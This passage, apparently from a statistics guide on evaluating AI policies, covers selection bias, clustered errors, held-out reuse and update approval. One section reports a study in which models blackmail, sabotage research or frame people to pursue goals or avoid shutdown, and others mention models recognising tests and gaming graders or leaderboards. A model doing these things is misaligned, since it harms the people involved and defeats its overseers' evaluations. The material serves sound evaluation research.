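Repeats help more in the selection stage, because pairing already cancels much of the variation in difficulty, and prediction noise is often most of what remains. Wang measured this on more than a hundred thousand pairs of models. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a typical pair tested once on the same problems must differ by about 8 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Averaging over many runs lowers this threshold to between 2 and 4 points. For two models trained separately from the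 same starting point and tested on SWE-bench Verified, data noise was about a sixth of prediction noise.

Two mistakes are easy to make with repeated runs. One is to run the whole test several times and use the spread of the totals as the error bar. That spread leaves out data noise, because the questions are the same every time. In Wang's example, model A gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and model B gets 52. Even if each model always answers a given question the same way, another 100 questions could easily reverse the order. The other mistake is to pool all the answers as if they came from different items. With 2,000 items and five runs each, this gives a standard error of 0.46 points when the correct figure is 0.79. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites the standard solution, which is to average the runs for each item and then calculate the standard error across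 items.

A developer can average the scores of several runs without changing the quantity they are estimating. Taking a majority vote among several answers changes that quantity because a system that votes is a different policy. Its score applies only if the developer will also use voting in deployment.

### Items that come in clusters

When items come in groups, such as questions about the same passage, each extra item from a group usually adds less information than an independent item would.

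The usual measure is Kish's design effect,

1 + ρc × (m − 1),

where m is the average number of items in a cluster and ρc is the correlation between two items in the same cluster. It is the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance. Suppose the 2,000 held-out items come from 100 repositories with 20 items each, and ρc is 0.1. The design effect is 2.9, the standard error rises from 1.0 points to 1.7, and the test is worth about 690 independent items. Another 2,000 items from the same repositories would raise this to only about 820. The same number from 100 new repositories would raise it to about 1,380.

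Even a small correlation within clusters matters if the clusters are large. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) calculates design effects for the paired differences between neighbouring models near the top of MMLU-Pro, treating its 14 subjects as clusters of about 859 questions. The median design effect was 1.88, but one pair of models had a design effect of 31.5. A design effect that large corresponds to a correlation of less than 0.04 and reduces some 12,000 questions to the equivalent of about 380 independent ones. The gap between those two models came mainly from a few subjects.

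In other cases the correction is modest. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark for research ideas, compares models on 1,200 pairs of proposals in 200 groups, each sharing the same background literature. Allowing for the groups made the confidence intervals 11% to 27% wider for the four models it reports, and the ranking stayed the same in all 10,000 resamples.

A developer can calculate a clustered standard error from the item scores. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) reproduces a formula that Evan Miller proposed for language-model evaluations in 2024. With s(i) as the score on item i and M as the mean score, it is

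√[SE² + (1/N²) × Σ (s(i) − M)(s(j) − M)],

where the sum covers every ordered pair of different items in the same cluster. If items in a cluster tend to lie on the same side of the mean, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. The alternative is a bootstrap that draws whole clusters instead of single items, which the software library *evalci* (2026) provides. Both become unreliable with few clusters. *GYROval* cites a rule of thumb of about 50, below which the usual formulas tend to give standard errors that are too small.

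Whether to make the correction depends on how the developer gets the items and how the score will be used. If deployment will contain the same 14 subjects in the same proportions, the subjects are fixed and only the questions within them are a sample. If the 14 subjects stand in for a much wider range, they are a small sample of that range.

Each cluster should go entirely to either the selection set or the held-out set. If ten questions about a passage help choose the prompt and ten more about the same passage check it, a prompt that happens to suit that passage will do well on both.

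### Holding out whole families and other kinds of test

A random split removes the effect of luck on particular items, but it can't show whether the policy works on other kinds of item. The held-out items are of the same kind as the selection items, so a policy that has adapted to that kind will pass.

To check for narrow tuning, the developer has to keep a whole family of tasks out of building and selection. For a customer-service assistant, this might be every request about one product line or every request in one language. Such checks are less precise because the number of families matters more than the number of items. If a policy's pass rate varies between families with a standard deviation of 10 points, its average over four held-out families has a standard error of at least 5 points, however many items they contain. A check of this size can detect a collapse but not a two-point drop.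 Running the original, untuned policy on the same families makes the comparison more precise.

Even new families of tests may share a format with the old ones. If every test puts the model in a short fictional scenario with an obvious temptation, the model may learn how to behave in such scenarios. Detecting this requires a different kind of test.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where this happened at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The test places a model in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue its goal or avoid being shut down by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average.

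The researchers first had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios similar to the test, and trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation. This lowered the rate only to 15%. They then generated responses with an extra instruction that encouraged ethical reasoning, and removed the instruction before training. In the resulting transcripts, the assistant explained why it acted as it did, and training on the best version lowered the rate to about 3%. Increasing the training data from about 29 million tokens to 85 million lowered it to about 1%.

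Training on scenarios like the test improved results on the test but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which cover a broader range of situations. Anthropic had used such scenarios to train a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. That model's blackmail rate was close to zero, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

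A much smaller data set, of only 3 million tokens, contains conversations in which the user, not the AI, faces an ethical dilemma. The assistant gives careful advice in line with Anthropic's constitution, the company's written account of how Claude should behave. Training on this data also lowered the rate on the original test to about 1%, and the model did better in an older version of the audit. The quality of the responses was crucial, since the rate was 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit the constitution.

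Training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs also improved behavior on the test, although these texts looked nothing like the test. In one experiment, it cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvements from this kind of training persisted when the researchers then trained the models with reinforcement learning.

Only the audit revealed the difference between the two training methods. Holding out items would have missed it, because a new batch of scenarios from the same generator would presumably have shown a rate of about 1% for both models, which would have been accurate for scenarios of that kind. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test, while earlier models sometimes resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of cases. The test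 therefore no longer helps in choosing between new models.

The experiments don't isolate similarity to the test as the cause, because the two data sets also differ in size, subject and the way Claude wrote the responses. The researchers also compared many data sets on the same three dilemmas, so the lowest rate is subject to the optimiser's curse, although a fall from 22% to 1% is far too large to be mainly luck. The audit covers a finite list of failures, and Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations that neither the dilemmas nor the audit includes.

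### When a model supplies the score

So far the developer has been able to run the chosen policy on a held-out item and see whether it passes. In many other decisions nobody can observe the result. A hospital's records show how each patient responded to the treatment they got, but not how they would have responded to another. Researchers who design a new rule for assigning treatments therefore often train a prediction model on past records, use it to pick the best treatment for each patient, and estimate the gain from its predictions.

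To see how common this is, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, searched ten years of *Management Science* and found 875 papers with relevant keywords. A language model narrowed these to 111 using titles and abstracts. The researchers then read the full texts and kept the 55 papers that estimated a model from data, used it to optimise a decision and reported the improvement. All but two evaluated the decision with a prediction model, and 35 used the same model that had chosen it.

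Many of the 53 papers defended their estimates by citing the model's quality, and 25 cited its accuracy. Eleven held out data to test the predictions but didn't use those data to evaluate the decisions. Nine gave a confidence interval for the improvement, but none of the intervals accounted for the optimisation.

Held-out accuracy is the wrong check here because it measures the model's average error on people's past decisions. The optimiser instead picks the decisions with the highest predicted outcomes, which are often the ones where the model is too optimistic. If such decisions are rare in the records, they barely affect the model's accuracy.

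In one of Bastani and colleagues' examples, past doses were spread evenly between 0 and 1. The benefit rises steadily to 100 at a dose of 0.99, then drops to zero at a dose of 1. A straight line fitted to these data explains 96% of the variation in benefit, in both old and new records. Choosing the dose with the highest predicted benefit gives a dose of 1, where the line predicts a benefit of 99.5 but the real benefit is zero. Fitting a second straight line to separate data doesn't help, because it makes the same mistake. By contrast, independent data remove the bias that the optimiser's curse causes when choosing from a list of policies.

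They also simulated the real problem of assigning refugees to 43 locations so that as many as possible find work. In the simulation, each person's chance of a job depends on the person and on the location but not on how well the two match, so when every location is full, no assignment can beat a random one. The researchers trained prediction models on 33,000 simulated refugees and used them to place 1,000 more. Using a method from an influential earlier study, they estimated a gain in employment of around 60%, when the true gain was zero. Published estimates for real refugees range from 22% to 75%.

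This shows that the method would have reported a large gain whether or not the published assignments work. As Bastani and colleagues make clear, it doesn't prove that they fail. After Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism privately, a group that included authors from the earlier study produced new estimates that don't rely on predicted outcomes. Bastani and colleagues describe these estimates as rigorously establishing gains.

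Such estimates use only the people whose actual placement matches the one the new rule would have chosen, and give more weight to those whose placement was unlikely. They are unbiased if the original placements were random with known probabilities. But if all 43 locations were equally likely, only about 23 of 1,000 refugees would match, so the estimates would be very noisy.

AI developers have a similar problem when a judge model grades the answers. Suppose the judge agrees with people on 95% of held-out answers from older policies. A developer who then tunes a new policy to score well with the judge may get a policy that produces the kind of answers the judge overrates. New items don't correct this, since the same judge will overrate the answers to those too. The developer needs independent grades for the chosen policy's own answers.

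The developer needs only a few of these grades if it uses them to correct the judge. Bastani and colleagues describe a similar estimator, which takes the model's predictions for every case and adds the average error measured on real outcomes. For example, the judge might pass 78% of the chosen policy's answers to 2,000 items. People grade a random 200 of those answers and pass 6 percentage points fewer than the judge did on the same 200, so the corrected score is 72%. A poor judge makes this estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. If the judge and the graders disagree on 16% of the answers, the correction alone has a standard error of 2.8 points.

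The table sets out which held-out evidence guards against each of these threats.

| Threat | What to hold out | What remains unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Luck in choosing a policy | New items from the same distribution, in whole clusters | Performance on other kinds of task |
| Luck in a tuning procedure | Each outer part of the data in turn, with a full new search each time | The particular policy that the developer releases |
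| Tuning to a narrow set of tasks | Whole task families | Behaviour that depends on the test format |
| Learning the test format | A different kind of test, such as an audit | Failures that no test covers |
| Errors in a judge or prediction model | Independent grades or real outcomes for the chosen policy | Mistakes in those grades, and outcomes that nobody records |

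## Reusing a held-out set and approving updates

A held-out score is unbiased the first time a developer uses the held-out set. If a policy fails and the developer adjusts it and tests it again on the same items, the held-out set becomes a selection set, even if the developer never compares two policies side by side. In the running example, a policy with a true pass rate of 70% has about a 3% chance of reaching the 72% threshold on 2,000 held-out items. If the developer tests up to 20 versions, each with a true pass rate of 70% and independent errors, the chance that one of them reaches the threshold is about 42%.

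That calculation assumes the developer learns nothing from the failures. If they see the scores, they can use each one to decide what to build next. This adaptive reuse can do much more damage.

### How feedback alone raises a score

An attack described by Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, works without any knowledge of the task. Imagine 2,000 yes-or-no questions whose answers are coin flips, so that nobody can really do better than 50%. The attacker never sees the answers, only the total score of each submission:

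1. Submit k answer sheets filled in at random.
2. Keep the ones that score at least 50%.
3. Answer each question the way most of the kept sheets do.

With 2,000 questions, the kept sheets score only about 50.9% on average, but the majority vote adds up their small advantages.

| Random sheets submitted | Best single sheet | Majority vote of the kept sheets |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 52.1% | 52.2% |
| 200 | 53.1% | 57% |
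| 2,000 | 53.8% | 71% |

These are approximate average scores on the 2,000 questions. On new questions, every sheet and every majority vote would score 50%.

Choosing the best-scoring single answer sheet produces the ordinary optimiser's curse. For k policies fixed in advance, the largest error is of order √((log k)/N), so it hardly grows after the first few hundred policies. The majority vote depends on the earlier scores, and its error is larger, of order √(k/N).

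The guarantees differ in the same way. If a developer fixes 20 policies in advance, Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound put all their scores on 2,000 items within 4.1 points of their true values, with 95% confidence. If each policy can depend on the exact scores before it, the bound has to cover every policy that any sequence of scores could lead to. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) count up to (N + 1)^(k − 1) such policies for N items and k submissions, which loosens the guarantee to about 19 points. This is a worst-case bound, and the attack above gains only about 2 points with 20 submissions.

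A careful analyst can get a similar result by accident. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 held-out examples and 10,000 variables, none of which is related to the label. The analyst keeps the variables that correlate with the label in the same direction on both sets, which looks like good practice, and combines the 500 strongest into a classifier. The classifier scores over 63% on the held-out set, but its true accuracy is 50%. Cross-validation would not have helped, because the analyst would still use the same data to pick the variables and test the classifier.

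### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues' remedy is to put a program between the analyst and the held-out data. The program, Thresholdout, reveals something new only when a result fails to hold up. Applied to AI policies, it works as follows:

1. Choose a threshold, such as 4 points, and a budget of B corrections.
2. For each policy the developer submits, calculate its score on the development items and on the held-out items.
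3. If the two scores differ by less than the threshold plus some random noise, return the development score.
4. Otherwise, return the held-out score plus random noise, and take one off the budget.
5. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

When a developer's development scores are close to the held-out scores, the developer learns almost nothing about the held-out items and so can't tailor a policy to them. The noise hides the effect of any single item on the remaining answers, which is the idea behind differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics about a group without exposing its members. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the number of held-out items, as long as the number of corrections grows more slowly than the square of the number of items.

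In the random-label experiment, Thresholdout stopped the overfitting with 10,000 held-out examples, but the proof requires far more. With the constants in the proof, a developer who wants to test 100 policies to within 5 points, with 95% confidence and a budget of 10 corrections, needs about 55 million held-out items. Giving each policy its own new test set would take only about 170,000 items in total, and reuse takes fewer items only after some 30,000 policies. Dwork and colleagues don't intend these constants for direct use, and they ran their experiment with looser settings. A developer who also uses looser settings is relying on the simulations, because the guarantee no longer applies.

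### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed their own method for competition leaderboards, where people mostly care about the best score so far. The Ladder keeps that score and a step size η:

1. Score the new submission on the held-out items.
2. If it beats the best released score by more than η, round it to the nearest multiple of η and release it as the new best.
3. Otherwise, show the old best score again.

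Scores lie between 0 and 1, so the best score can rise only about 1/η times. Every submission that doesn't raise it gets the same uninformative reply. Together, these limits restrict the number of possible histories, and a union bound over them gives an error of order (log k/N)^(1/3) for the best score.

With 50,000 items and a well-chosen step, the bound guarantees that the best score is accurate to within about 9 points after 100 submissions and 10 points after 10,000. If the leaderboard released exact scores, the guarantee would be about 10 points after 100 submissions, and there would be none after 10,000. The Ladder therefore protects against very long sequences of submissions, but its bound is too loose to confirm a two-point difference.

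Since a good step size is hard to choose in advance, Blum and Hardt also offer a version that sets the step size automatically. A submission has to beat the current best by one standard error of the paired difference, which would be about 0.9 points for 2,000 items in the running example. This version has no proven guarantee. In a simulated attack on 4,000 random labels, its reported scores had only a small bias, while exact scores became badly inflated. On 1,785 real submissions to a photo-quality competition on Kaggle, it produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's leaderboard, so honest competitors would have lost little.

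The protection weakens if one person can use several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Several teams in one company would create the same problem if each had its own ladder on the same held-out set and they shared what they learned.

### Why years of reuse did little harm

These methods guard against the worst case. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 Kaggle competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. Kaggle scores submissions on a public part of the test set during the competition and uses a private part for the final ranking. If competitors had overfitted to the public part, their scores would be lower on the private part.

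Most of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy showed little overfitting. The average difference between public and private scores was usually within 2 percentage points and about as likely to be negative as positive. Five competitions had larger drops. In one, the public and private parts of the test set were not comparable. Three had very small test sets, and the fifth had about 4,000 recordings from only seven people. The top 10% of submissions showed some signs of overfitting, typically less than one point. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum for a test set.

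That suggestion matters for AI developers, who often have a few hundred items. In the four largest accuracy competitions, the public test sets had between about 3,000 and 530,000 items. The study reasonably treats competitions with tiny test sets as outliers, but those most resemble a small safety evaluation. Kaggle also limits how often competitors can submit.

Mania and colleagues attribute part of the result to the similarity between models. They compared 66 image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard benchmark with 50,000 test images. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6, the value in the running example, so the models share much of their luck.

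The size of the test set helps too. If the models are fixed in advance, 50,000 images are enough to measure about 257,000 of them to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, even without allowing for similarity between models. Allowing for it raises that number about fourfold. Mania and colleagues need stronger assumptions about similarity when models are chosen adaptively. They expect several explanations to be true at once, including that people mostly check whether they have beaten the previous best, which is roughly what the Ladder enforces.

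These results, from 2015 and 2019, concern human competitors and classifiers. Recent work tests AI agents, which can submit far more often. Bertran and colleagues gave their agents yes-or-no feedback, using a version of the Ladder, and found little overfitting. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) extends the Ladder to benchmarks with several criteria, such as accuracy and cost, whose weights may change. A model that is unremarkable under the current weights may become the best when they change, so the extended method tracks the best models across different weightings.

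### Is the update better than the policy it replaces?

After choosing a policy, a developer usually improves it and then has to decide whether to replace the old version with the new one. Reusing the old version's results on the selection items would save half the runs, but those results are inflated because the old version was chosen for its high scores on those items.

The inflation in the selected policy's score works in the developer's favour when deciding whether to approve an update. In the running example with correlated errors, the best of 20 equal policies scores about 72.4% on the 500 selection items. Suppose the developer fine-tunes it and its true pass rate stays at 70%. On average, the new version will seem about 2.4 points worse if it inherits none of the old one's luck on these items, and equal if it inherits all of it. The update doesn't look like an improvement on average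 in either case.

A lower average doesn't by itself limit how often a useless update passes a test. Chen and Li (2026) prove such a limit for the exact McNemar test in *When the Winner's Curse Protects*. The test uses only the items where the two versions get different results. Here is an invented example with 256 items.

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version passes** | 170 | 12 |
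| **Old version fails** | 25 | 49 |

The update repaired 25 failures and caused 12 regressions. If it were no better than the old version, each of these 37 disagreements would have at most a 50% chance of being a repair. The p-value is the chance of getting at least 25 heads in 37 fair coin tosses, which is 0.024. This is below the 0.05 threshold, so the developer approves the update. Approval requires at least 24 repairs out of 37 disagreements, or at least 9 out of 10. With fewer than 5 disagreements, even repairs in every case would not be enough.

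The exact test matters when the two versions disagree on only a few items. An ordinary z-test on 256 items would approve an update with three repairs and no regressions. But if two equally good versions disagree on three items, all three will be repairs by chance one time in eight.

Chen and Li's proof considers the items on which the old and new versions disagree. Each is either a repair, which the old version failed, or a regression, which it passed. The old version was more likely to win the original selection if it passed an item than if it failed it. Given that it won, repairs can therefore only be less likely than they would be on fresh items. This keeps the chance of approving a useless update at or below 5%, however strongly the original candidates' results were correlated.

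### What the extra pairs are worth

With 256 new runs, a developer can test the new version on all 256 selection items and get 256 pairs. In a fresh audit, the developer has to run both versions on every new item, so 256 runs give only 128 pairs. With 334 runs, the developer can test the new version on the 256 old items and both versions on 39 new ones, which gives 295 pairs, compared with 167 in a fresh audit.

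Those pairs also understate real improvements, because luck raised the old version's score. By Chen and Li's approximation, when the budget equals the number of selection items, reuse is better than a fresh audit at detecting an improvement if this luck reduces the measured gain by less than about 29% of the true gain. In their studies, with three candidates and 256 items, the measured gain was 1.1 to 1.8 points too low on average, so reuse should help with true gains above roughly 4 to 6 points. With 20 candidates and 2.4 points of luck, none of which the new version inherits, the true gain would have to be above 8 points, and a fresh audit would usually detect a gain that large anyway.

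Chen and Li tested this in two prospective studies, fixing every decision before they looked at the final test results. They fine-tuned two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B, on word inflection, and Qwen3-8B alone on sorting banking queries by intent. Half of the updates used a training recipe meant to help, and the rest used recipes meant to cause forgetting or overfitting.

| | Banking queries (256 runs) | Word inflection (334 runs) |
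|---|---|---|
| Helpful recipes approved with reuse | 22 of 24 | 26 of 32 |
| Helpful recipes approved by a fresh audit | 21 of 24 | 28 of 32 |
| Harmful recipes approved with reuse | 0 of 24 | 1 of 32 |
| Harmful recipes approved by a fresh audit | 0 of 24 | 0 of 32 |
| Accuracy with reuse minus accuracy with a fresh audit (points) | 0.23 (−0.90 to 1.36) | −0.22 (−0.72 to 0.27) |

The brackets show 95% confidence intervals. Neither study showed that reuse gives better accuracy than a fresh audit of equal cost. The helpful updates raised accuracy by 10 points or more on average, so the fresh audit already approved most of them. The one harmful recipe that reuse approved had actually improved that model by 1.9 points. Reuse did better across 112 earlier inflection trials, approving 88% of the updates compared with 77% for the fresh audit, but that comparison was retrospective.

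Reuse did save more runs. Either audit can stop once the remaining items can't change the decision. With reuse, the developer already knows which items the old version passed. An update can't repair those items, so a bad update fails early. On the banking queries, early stopping would have saved an average of 96 of the 256 runs with reuse and 48 with a fresh audit.

### When the protection fails

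The proof requires the developer to choose the update's training method, data and random seeds without using the selection items. They can write one recipe for every candidate in advance and then train only the winner's update. But they can't read the winner's failures on those items and write new training data to correct them, although many updates begin that way.

Developers also can't train several updates and use the selection items to pick one. Chen and Li construct an example with three equally common kinds of item. The old version passes only the first kind, one update passes only the second, and another passes only the third, so all three have the same true pass rate. On 19 reused items, the test approves each update 2.8% of the time when it is the only candidate. If the developer picks whichever update scored higher and tests that one, the false-approval rate is 5.3%. The excess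 over 5% is tiny, but it would grow with more updates to choose from. The developer can instead choose the update on separate development items or run a fresh audit.

The selection and the audit must also use the same pass/fail score, and the items must be independent of each other. A passed audit means only that the new version is probably better than the old one. In these studies, the new version's score on the selection items was also usually too high, by up to 1.5 points, so that score can't be used to show that the policy meets a release threshold.

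### Approving a series of updates

Chen and Li's guarantee covers one update, but an agent that keeps improving itself may propose hundreds, each influenced by the outcomes of earlier ones. Sun, Zeng and colleagues propose a method for this case, called REUSE, in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026). It starts with a held-out set not used in development. In each round, the agent proposes up to K changes, and a separate program compares each with the current version using the same exact test. The agent learns only which change the program approved, if any.

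Like Bertran and colleagues, Sun and colleagues count every sequence of decisions that could have occurred. In round t, after p approvals, the error allowance for each comparison is

α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × K^(p + 1)],

where α is the error allowed over the whole run and C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to place p approvals among the earlier rounds. Half of each allowance goes to the test, and half to a lower limit on the size of the improvement. With probability at least 1 − α, every approved change is a real improvement, and the sum of the lower limits is a safe estimate of the total progress.

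The method requires more evidence as the run goes on. The table shows the smallest gain that the method reliably detects, calculated with Sun and colleagues' formula and assuming one change per round, an α of 5% and versions that disagree on 17% of items.

| Point in the run | 2,000 items | 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 2.9 points | 1.3 points |
| Round 20, after 5 approvals | 6.2 points | 2.8 points |
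| Round 200, after 10 approvals | 9.8 points | 4.4 points |

This makes much better use of the items than dividing them up. A developer with 10,000 items who expects 20 updates could give each update its own 500, but would then reliably detect only gains of more than 6 points.

In Sun and colleagues' experiments, a language-model agent spent 200 rounds improving a program that classifies forest types. Under other approval rules, up to 20.7% of the approved changes were not real improvements, as measured on 50,000 separate examples. With REUSE, there were none. The final programs were almost equally good, with the best alternative at most 0.04 points ahead, so bad approvals need not have reduced accuracy much, but they would still have made the agent's record of progress look better than it was. The agent had 20,000 development examples to learn from, which made it easier to do without detailed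 feedback from the held-out set.

### How many looks, and when to replace the items

The simplest way to make a held-out set last is to report only "pass" or "fail" and stop at the first pass. Each attempt then happens only if all the earlier ones failed, so the developer can treat the attempts as if they were all chosen in advance, and only has to divide the permitted error between them. Suppose the developer has 2,000 held-out items and wants at most a 5% chance, across all attempts, of passing a policy whose true pass rate is below 72%. With one attempt, the policy has to score about 73.7%. With five planned attempts, the threshold for each rises to about 74.3%, and with 20 it rises to about 74.8%. The developer has to set the number of attempts before the first one, and include attempts by every team that uses the set.

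This works only if the developer learns nothing else about the results. An exact score, a breakdown by topic or a transcript of a failed item gives the developer something to tune to. Developers can have that information when they need it to fix a problem, but the items they have looked at then belong to the development set. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026), a review of claims about self-improving AI, likewise separates the scores that guide development from the audit that tests whether the claimed improvement is real.

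Replacing a few items at a time removes only part of the bias from reuse. If a policy's score on 2,000 items is 2 points too high because of reuse, swapping 500 for new ones leaves it about 1.5 points too high. It is better to score the new items separately and move the old ones to development. The developer should also run the current policy on the new items, in case they are harder or easier than the old ones.

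A held-out set can become too insensitive for approving updates before anyone has overfitted to it. By round 20 in the table above, a test on 2,000 items can reliably detect only gains of about 6 points. If a typical update adds 2 points, the test will reject most real improvements, and the developer needs new items.

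## When the fresh score is lower: finding the cause

A policy that won a comparison will usually score lower on new items, but selection luck explains only a limited drop. In the running example with correlated errors, the best of 20 equal policies averages 72.4% on the 500 selection items and 70% on 2,000 fresh ones. The drop averages 2.4 points, with a standard deviation of about 2 points. If the score instead fell from 72.4% to 65%, the developer should look for another cause, because luck would produce a drop that large less than 1% of the time.

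The theory of sample-average approximation predicts a drop only for policies chosen using the old items, and it predicts roughly how large the drop will be. If other policies also drop, or if the winner's drop is several times the calculated inflation, something besides selection is lowering the scores.

| Cause | How it works | Distinguishing sign | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection luck | The winner happened to suit the old items | Only selected policies drop, by about the calculated inflation | Run unselected policies on both sets |
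| Leaked items | Old items or their answers were in the training data | The model can reproduce old items or solutions | Ask for them, and try models trained before the items existed |
| A harder or different fresh set | The new items come from another distribution | All policies tend to drop, and people may find the new items harder too | Have people attempt both sets |
| A gamed scoring rule | The policy does what the grader rewards without doing the task well | Independent graders disagree with the score, even on old items | Have experts grade the outputs |
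| Selective reporting | The developer published only the best results | Outsiders' results are lower, and some results are missing | Ask for a log of every variant and test |
| Test recognition | The model behaves differently when it recognises a test | The score changes when the same request looks less like a test | Run each item in two versions |
| A different setup | New tools, prompts or limits make it a different policy | The score on the old items changes too | Rerun the old items in the new setup |

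A fresh set does not reveal all of these problems. A policy that scores well because the grader is flawed keeps its high score on new items, and so does a model that recognises tests if the new items look like tests.

Selective reporting doesn't always inflate scores through luck. A company that tests 27 variants and publishes one gets the inflation that comes from choosing among 27 candidates. But if a company runs one model on 20 benchmarks and publishes the best five results, it may mostly be showing what the model is good at. Those five scores could hold up well on new items of the same kinds and still give a misleading picture of the model.

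### Comparing the winner with unselected policies

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, split the drop on a fresh test set into three parts. Let M′(k) be policy k's observed score on the fresh items, and μ′(k) its true score over the distribution that supplies them. Then

M(k) − M′(k) = [M(k) − μ(k)] + [μ(k) − μ′(k)] + [μ′(k) − M′(k)].

The first bracket is the error in the old score, including any error from luck or tuning on the old items. The second is the change in the policy's true score between the two distributions. The third is the sampling error on the fresh items, which averages to zero because nobody used those items to choose the policy.

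If nobody selected the policy, the first bracket averages zero as well, so its average drop equals the change in true score. For the winner, the first bracket averages the inflation. Subtracting one drop from the other gives, on average,

winner's drop − unselected policy's drop = inflation + (winner's change in true score − unselected policy's change).

If the fresh items are harder for both policies by the same amount, the last term is zero and the comparison gives the inflation.

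The table applies this to the running example, using the average of all 20 policies as the reference. That average should include the winner because the errors of all 20 policies average zero, and leaving out the luckiest policy would pull the average error slightly below zero.

| Situation | Winner's average drop (points) | Average drop of all 20 (points) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
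| Luck only | 2.4 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Luck, and a fresh set that is 3 points harder | 5.4 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Luck, and leaked items that raised every old score by 3 points | 5.4 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Leaked items that raised one policy's old score by 5 points | 5.0 | 0.2 | 4.8 |

The comparison separates luck from a harder fresh set, but it can't separate a harder set from a leak that helped every policy equally. Such a leak is a concern with 20 variants of one base model, because they would all have seen the same leaked items. When a leak helped only one policy, the difference is about twice what luck would give, but the developer might get the same result by studying the winner's failures on the old items and fixing those particular cases.

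Using a single losing policy as the reference can give very misleading results. As Xu and colleagues point out, among equally good models, luck raises the scores near the top of a ranking and lowers those near the bottom. In the running example, the runner-up's score is also about 1.8 points too high, so comparing the winner with it would show a difference of only 0.6 points. The last-place policy's score is about 2.4 points too low, so comparing the winner with it would show a difference of 4.8 points.

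A policy from outside the list, such as the version now in use, avoids this problem if nobody chose it using the same items, but it makes the comparison less precise. With 2,000 fresh items, the standard error of the difference is about 1.7 points when the reference is one outside policy and 0.9 when it is the average of all 20. With the single reference, an inflation of 2.4 points would often be hard to distinguish from zero. However, running all 20 policies on the fresh items takes 40,000 runs, which is a lot for explaining a two-point drop.

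### The ImageNet replication

Researchers had been using the same ImageNet images to compare classifiers for almost a decade when Recht and colleagues built a new test set. They followed the original procedure as closely as they could, taking photographs from the same website, Flickr, and a similar period, and having crowdworkers check the labels in much the same way. On the 10,000 new images, models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower than on the original 50,000. The model with the highest original score fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and the much older AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0%.

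Choosing the luckiest models can't explain a drop of this size. With 50,000 images, a score near 75% has a standard error of about 0.2 points. Even the highest score among 1,000 equally good models with independent errors would be only about 0.6 points too high.

Years of tuning to the same images could in theory do more damage than that. Recht and colleagues reasoned that if tuning were to blame, later models should lose the most, because they had been through more rounds of it. Instead, later models lost slightly less. Each extra point on the original set went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one, and the ranking hardly changed. Recht and colleagues could not rule out that reuse had caused about the same drop in every model.

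Their leading explanation was that the new images were harder. They had recorded each image's selection frequency, the share of crowdworkers who said the image matched its label. The main new set had an average selection frequency of 73%, close to the 71% they measured for the original images, but accuracy on it was on average 11.8 points lower than on the original set. When they built a new set from the images that workers selected most often, accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original. Both new sets came from the same pool of photographs, and the researchers had removed incorrect labels from both.

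The new set was still much harder than its matching selection frequencies would suggest. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to the matching itself. Recht and colleagues had estimated each image's selection frequency from about ten workers. The Flickr pool probably contained more unclear images than ImageNet, whose creators had already filtered theirs. If seven or eight out of ten workers selected an image, that result was therefore more likely to be luck for a Flickr image than for an ImageNet image.

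Engstrom and colleagues illustrate this with two piles of coins, one with coins that always land heads and one with fair coins. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that landed heads every time. Those coins now have the same record as the rigged ones, but they will land heads only half the time in later flips.

When Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 new workers, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. After they corrected for the bias, only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point drop they analysed remained unexplained. Much of the drop came from selecting images, rather than models, on noisy estimates. Anyone who builds a fresh set by matching it to an old one on a noisy measure of difficulty can make the same mistake.

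The replication also shows why the reference policies should be about as good as the winner. On the line that Recht and colleagues fitted for ImageNet, a model that originally scored ten points lower drops about 1.1 points more. On CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark they also rebuilt, it drops 6.9 points more. Comparing a winner with much weaker policies could therefore completely hide a couple of points of luck.

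### A new grade-school mathematics test

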